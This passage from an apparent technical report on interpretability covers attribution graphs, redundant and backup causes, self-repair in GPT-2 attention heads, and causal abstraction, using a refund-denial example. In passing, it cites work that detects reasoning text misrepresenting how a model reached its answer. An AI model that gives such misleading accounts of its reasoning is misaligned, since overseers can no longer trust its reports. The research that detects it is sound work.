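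Probabilities can connect the graphs instead. The first graph helps explain why a quotation had a probability of 0.9, and the second helps explain why a denial then had a probability of 0.5. The probability of 0.8 after a day count applies to a reply the model did not write, so explaining it would require a third graph, made from text in which the reply counts the days.

Tokens in a reply are connected through the model's internal activations as well as through the sampled words. In a standard language model, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so they stay the same as the reply grows. A feature on an early token can therefore appear in the graphs of many later tokens.

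Lindsey and colleagues found this when Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features appeared in the graphs for both the last word and "like". When the researchers suppressed them, the model changed the wording in the middle of the line so that it could end in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word they had chosen, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

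A chain built only from sampled words would miss a feature that influences several of them. Suppose a feature for refusing is active at the end of the customer's message and is partly responsible for both the policy quotation and the word "unable". Graphs for both tokens would contain this feature at the same position. An investigator could inhibit it while keeping the quotation in place to see how much of the denial's probability depended on the feature.

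Current methods for reasoning text use many graphs but don't connect them causally. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replace Llama 3.1 8B's MLPs with transcoders and make one graph for each step the model writes. They summarise each graph with statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected, and train a classifier on these to recognise incorrect steps. Given one incorrect and one correct arithmetic step, the classifier rates the incorrect one as more suspicious 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best method that didn't use graphs. On school-level word problems, the figures are 70 and 63 per cent.

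The graphs therefore contain information about errors that simpler measurements miss, although the patterns differ between kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual features, which is better evidence of a cause than the classifier's accuracy. But each graph covers only one step, and the method doesn't trace how an error in one step leads to an error in the next.

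Shen and colleagues arrange their sentence graphs in a sequence to detect reasoning text that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. They compress each graph into a list of numbers and link sentences that are adjacent or have similar lists. Two sentences can be adjacent or similar without either having influenced the other, so the sequence isn't a causal account of the completion.

### Attribution graphs on the seven tests

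The scores below are for a graph of one sampled token, with interventions in the original model to check it.

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actuality | mostly | The features were active when the model wrote the token, but the replacement model only approximates how they interacted. |
| Contrast | yes, if chosen | Tracing the difference between two logits names the alternative. |
| Redundancy | partly | Parallel routes can appear, but an inactive backup does not. |
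| Route | yes, within limits | The graph traces intermediate steps, except those that work by changing attention. |
| Minimality | no | Pruning removes weak nodes, not every node the token could do without. |
| Stated chance | for one token | The network gives the actual probability, and an intervention is needed for the probability without the cause. |
| Plausible alternative | often not | Many interventions push features to values they would never normally have. |

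Activation patching does better on the last test when both prompts are realistic, but it doesn't explain the steps between the copied activations and the output. It works well in combination with a graph. If the graph suggests that the "too late" feature mattered, the investigator can set that feature to the value it takes on the prompt with a 20-day-old purchase, then report the probability of "unable" at the original and new values, neither of which is exaggerated.

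## Redundant and distributed causes inside the network

Suppose an attribution graph shows a "request too late" feature promoting the word "unable", but switching that feature off in the original network doesn't change the probability of "unable". The graph may be wrong, or the feature may be a cause that the test failed to detect because another feature was promoting the word strongly enough to produce it alone.

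### Mueller's two arguments

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on single components mislead researchers in predictable ways. One argument concerns duplicates:

1. Researchers usually change one component at a time and call it a cause if the output changes.
2. If two components are each enough to produce the output, changing either one leaves the output as it was.
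3. Trained networks contain many duplicates. Engineers can delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without much loss of performance.
4. Such experiments therefore miss some of the causes.

The third premise needs the most support. The argument requires overdetermination, and Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. More often, the effects of components add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But effects stop adding up when a response saturates. If either of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum activation, removing one of them barely lowers the third neuron's activation.

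Mueller also argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a quick search. Networks may duplicate some kinds of behaviour more than others, and the missed causes would then be a biased sample.

The other argument concerns chains:

1. An arrow in a circuit diagram usually records only that one component affects the next.
2. A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without the output depending on A, as with the boulder and the hiker.
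3. Halpern gives conditions under which dependence does carry through. One set requires that A can bring about every value of B and that every route from A to the output passes through B.
4. Many neurons feed into each neuron, and the residual stream carries information around any one of them, so these conditions rarely hold in a network.
5. A path in the diagram therefore doesn't show that its starting point mattered to the output.

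The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is an exception, because everything has to pass through it. But it carries so much information that treating it as one step explains little.

Researchers who keep only the components that change the output lose the ones that explain how an intermediate step came about, but keeping every local influence makes the diagram too large to read.

Mueller's case study shows what the stricter rule can leave out. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia 70M, a very small open model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. One feature they found promotes the next item in a sequence, but it appeared in their diagram with no inputs. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's prediction. The new diagram starts with features for particular numbers, which feed into features for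 lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. A parallel path starts with features that respond to any comma and leads to features that respond only to commas between numbers.

The sequence feature therefore depends mainly on numbers, which the original diagram did not show. The new diagram also includes features for numbered citations, perhaps only because the test texts contained many of them. Mueller labelled the features by hand and studied a single case, so the result illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

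### Removing a cause and restoring it

Suppose the customer's item was also a sale item, and two features are active when the model writes "unable", one for "request too late" and one for "sale item". The logit of "unable" minus the logit of "happy" is 2 if at least one of these features is active and −2 if neither is. If these are the only possible words, the probability of "unable" at temperature 1 is 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

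Removing either feature alone leaves the probability at 0.88, while removing both lowers it to 0.12. An investigator can also start from a prompt about a recent, full-price purchase, where neither feature is active, and copy in one feature's value from the actual run. Copying in either one raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. Researchers call removing features from the actual run noising, and copying them into the other run denoising.

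As with the lightning and the match, Halpern's definition names the two features together as the cause, and neither alone.

The table compares this OR arrangement with three others. In an AND arrangement, the word needs both features, and in an ADDER each contributes half. In the last row, the main feature suppresses a backup, which becomes active only if the main feature is removed. The numbers are changes in the logit difference.

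| Arrangement | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Main feature and silent backup | 0 for either | 4 | 4 for the main feature, 0 for the backup |

Restoration finds duplicates that were active in the actual run, but it can't find backups that were inactive, because it copies their inactive values. To find a backup, an investigator has to remove the main feature first and then test what else affects the output.

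*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gate names to explain why searches for circuits miss some connections. A circuit here is a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Many searches try removing connections one at a time. With an OR gate, removing the first of two connections changes nothing, so the search discards it. The other connection is now necessary, so the search keeps it. The order of the search determines which one it keeps. A method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal may find neither, since removing either one alone has almost no effect.

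Their remedy is to search for connections by removal and by restoration, then compare the results. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a task that several later studies also use, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

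Removing one connection to an OR gate changed little, as expected, because the method selects such connections for having little effect. More informatively, removing two connections to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two connections to an ADDER did clearly more damage than removing one. OR gates nearly always joined components with the same function, while AND gates joined components with different functions.

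The combined circuits were also more complete, meaning that deleting them hurt the network's performance more. When run alone, they reproduced the network's behaviour no better, because one working route is enough for that. The sorting assumes that the two searches should return the same number of connections, so it can misclassify ADDER connections if one search returns too many.

Removing an attention head and restoring it can give very different estimates of its importance. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran the name task on 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the second prompt of each pair had no repeated name. They measured the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Restoring one head, the ninth in layer 9, raised the margin by 2.58 on average, while removing the same head lowered it by only 0.29. The head ranks first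 of 144 by restoration and twelfth by removal.

By contrast, removing the heads that detect the repeated name did noticeable damage, but restoring one alone did almost nothing, because its contribution depends on information from other heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two measurements shrinks as the prompts' activations become more alike. In a grammar task where one word changed from singular to plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. Comparing a 40-day-old purchase with a 20-day-old one should therefore give fairly consistent results, but comparing such similar prompts can't reveal components that do the same work on both.

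### Backup heads and self-repair

The name task also produced the best-known example of a backup. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three, the model still favoured the right name because other heads took over the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of this self-repair to the rescaling of activations and part to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair probably had no single mechanism.

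Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the discovery into a method for finding backup heads. They measure how much damage removing each head does, first with the name movers in place and then with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. They also prove that no score based only on single components in the intact network can always distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component.

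Given one of the eight known backup heads and another head chosen at random, the method ranked the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time. The best score computed from the intact network did so 67 per cent of the time. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage but identified the backups no better than chance, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

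Removing the name movers lowered the average margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again but froze the backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. This is Halpern's test for preemption, and the effect it measures for the name movers is 0.85, about three times the 0.28 measured by removal alone.

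But even a margin of 1.72 makes the right name more than five times as likely as the other. The frozen test shows that the name movers raised the chance of "Mary", but it doesn't show that the model would have written "John" without them.

The backups were also already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed anything. They were more like a second thrower who throws harder when Suzy is absent than like Billy waiting to throw. The evidence is weaker outside this task. The method's ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

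Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the usual description of these backup heads is too simple. Of the four that most resemble name movers, three had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another head fit the description better, with an effect that grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and yet another went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Some of the disagreement with Gong and colleagues may come from how each team removed heads and measured contributions, but a group's total effect can also hide large differences between its heads.

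A more basic disagreement is over whether anything switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components respond to the main one all the time. They had four open models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the actual value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component r to the verdict was then roughly a straight line:

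Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣ λ

If γᵣ is negative, the component contributes more as the core signal gets weaker. To an experimenter who only removes the core, this steady response looks like a backup switching on. In Gong and colleagues' figures, the backups contribute 0.57 before removal and 1.68 after it. If removal sets λ to 0, these values fit a line with an intercept of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11. But any two points fit a line, so removal alone can't show whether the backups respond steadily or switch on when the core is removed.

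Ahmad and colleagues therefore tested intermediate values. Lines fitted to three points predicted two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 of them with a negative slope. On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues also found that removing more name movers increased the backups' response, which fits a gradual response better than an on-off switch.

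The steady response is the better-supported account for these two tasks. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one type of question, with one-word answers, and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions they found may not hold elsewhere. If they are right, preemption is often the wrong model for self-repair, because the supposed backup was already affecting the output in the actual run.

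Their scale also shows why setting a feature to zero can be a poor way to remove it. Suppose the "too late" feature has activation 3.0 for the 40-day-old purchase and 1.0 for the 20-day-old one. Halfway is 2.0, so an activation of zero corresponds to λ = −2. Setting the feature to zero therefore overshoots the value for an on-time request instead of just removing the information that the request is late, and may produce a response that neither prompt would.

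### Does a second circuit appear?

If networks routinely contain backups, deleting a whole circuit should sometimes reveal another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup circuit in four open models. Their task contrasts "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, with "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. For each model, they tried circuits of different sizes and found the smallest that restored at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. This circuit contained 1.7 per cent of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7 and 13 per cent in the other models.

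Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6 per cent of the difference. After the circuit was deleted, the best replacement found in the rest of the network restored less than 0.1 per cent. When only the top 20 connections were deleted, the best replacement restored between 2 and 6 per cent, so neither search found a strong backup.

Punzo and colleagues note that their search might miss some kinds of backup, such as one spread thinly over many connections. They may also have cut off the backup's input. One of the most important connections carries the text into the first layer's MLP, and removing it would disable both the main route and a backup if both depend on it. The result is evidence against a compact, independent second circuit for this task. It doesn't conflict with the findings on the name task, where the backups still had access to the text.

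Researchers can also find many circuits without deleting any. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must produce D. They used five sets of words (four frequency bands and a mixed control) and searched three times per set in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, which might suggest that the models process rare words in a special way.

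The circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and those found only with common words helped with rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands gave at least 99 per cent of the full circuit's performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same procedure correctly detected that the rules used different components. The main test could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about one or two percentage points, or specialisation in features within a component.

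They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the search excluded. Doing so raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Repeated searches in the same frequency band also gave different circuits, whereas the circuits from Punzo and colleagues' repeated searches overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent. The search methods may explain the difference, since Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time and Punzo and colleagues ranked them with gradients. Chen and colleagues found that a gradient ranking varied much less between searches but was the worst at finding OR connections. Stable results therefore don't show that a circuit is unique, because the method may miss the same duplicates every time.

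### Neurons, features and layers

So far the candidate causes have been components that someone chose in advance, and a different choice can change which ones count as causes. In the two-unit layer from the start of the report, the activations (3, 1) are the sum of politeness (1, 1) at strength 2 and refusal (1, −1) at strength 1. Suppose the model writes "unable" whenever refusal is above 0.5.

| Set to zero | Activations afterwards | Refusal | "Unable"? |
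|---|---|---|---|
| first unit | (0, 1) | −0.5 | no |
| second unit | (3, 0) | 1.5 | yes |
| refusal direction | (2, 2) | 0 | no |
| politeness direction | (1, −1) | 1 | yes |
| whole layer | (0, 0) | 0 | no |

Only the refusal direction isolates what the word depended on. An investigator who studies single units would call the first unit a cause and the second an obstacle, and would learn nothing about refusal. One who studies whole layers would correctly find that the layer mattered, but would count politeness as part of the cause, though it made no difference.

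The problem gets worse as more neurons represent the same concept. Suppose the strength of refusal is the average of 100 neurons, all with activation 1, and the model writes "unable" whenever the average is above 0.5. Setting one neuron to 0 lowers the average only to 0.99, so no single neuron is a cause. By Halpern's definition, every set of exactly 50 neurons is a cause, and there are about 10²⁹ such sets. If we treat the average as a single variable, it is the one cause. All these statements are correct, but only the last helps someone who wants to know why the model wrote "unable".

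Mueller recommends that researchers state which units they treat as causes. Doing so makes claims easier to compare but doesn't establish which units are right.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction offers a standard for choosing units. A simple algorithm describes a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on matching parts of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as two processes that "unfold in the same way, under any intervention".

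A simple algorithm for the refund decision would have one intermediate variable, "late", which is true if the purchase is more than 30 days old, and would deny the refund if "late" is true. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, an investigator first needs an alignment, which maps "late" to part of the network's activations. The investigator then carries out an interchange intervention, which makes the same change in the network and the algorithm. Activation patching copies that part of the activations from the run on the 20-day prompt into the run on the 40-day prompt, and the matching swap in the algorithm sets "late" to false, so the algorithm grants the refund. The algorithm passes this test if the network also grants the refund.

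Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The part of the network being tested can be a set of neurons, a set of directions, or something that only a more complicated mapping can extract. Software usually finds the mapping by training it to make the network agree with the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task meets this standard for any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer preserves all information about the input and could produce any output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Because the activations then identify the input uniquely, a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and find activations that make the network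 give that answer. The agreement comes from the mapping, so it isn't evidence of how the network normally computes.

They showed that software can learn such mappings in practice. On a version of the name task, a non-linear mapping reached 100 per cent accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Linear mappings came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

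One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as most research on language models already does. The theorem then no longer applies, and the linear results followed the model's actual ability much more closely. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though it cites small networks trained on artificial tasks that do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but it doesn't hold for every network.

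Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples held out from training. This weakens another reply, that the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, and that a mapping which has merely memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. A more practical safeguard is to train the same kind of mapping on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence for the algorithm.

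This criticism applies less to the features in an attribution graph, because the transcoder learns them without researchers specifying which algorithm to find. But researchers still group and label the features afterwards, and a different transcoder could split the same activations into different features.

### "This feature caused the output"

A positive result from an experiment on the actual run is fairly reliable. In the earlier graph for the word "unable", the "too late" feature had an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.4, and the logit difference was 0. If the investigator lowers the activation to 1.0, its value for the 20-day-old purchase, and only this path responds, the logit difference falls by 0.8 and the probability of "unable" falls from 0.5 to 0.31. Self-repair could make the measured drop smaller, but the experiment would still show that an activation of 3.0 rather than 1.0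 raised the probability of the word.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. Before concluding that a feature played no part, the investigator should test it again with likely duplicates removed, and try restoring it in the other prompt. If restoring it produces the word, the feature's value from the actual run was enough to produce the word in that setting. The word still may not have depended on the feature in the actual run, because something else there may also have been sufficient.

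Evidence from other prompts can suggest candidate causes but can't replace these experiments. Most of the circuits above describe averages over hundreds of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Franco and colleagues, which found that the circuits for individual prompts on the name task fell into distinct families and that the same name mover head carried different information in different families. A feature that usually matters when a model denies refunds may therefore have had no effect on this denial.

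The claim also has to be about "a cause" rather than "the cause", because a set of neurons, the direction they encode and the layer that contains them can all pass the same test. They are the same process described at different levels of detail. The experiment also shows only a change in probability. If the sampler assigns "unable" to the lower end of the interval, lowering the feature to 1.0 with the same random draws would have changed the word in 38 per cent of the runs that produced it.
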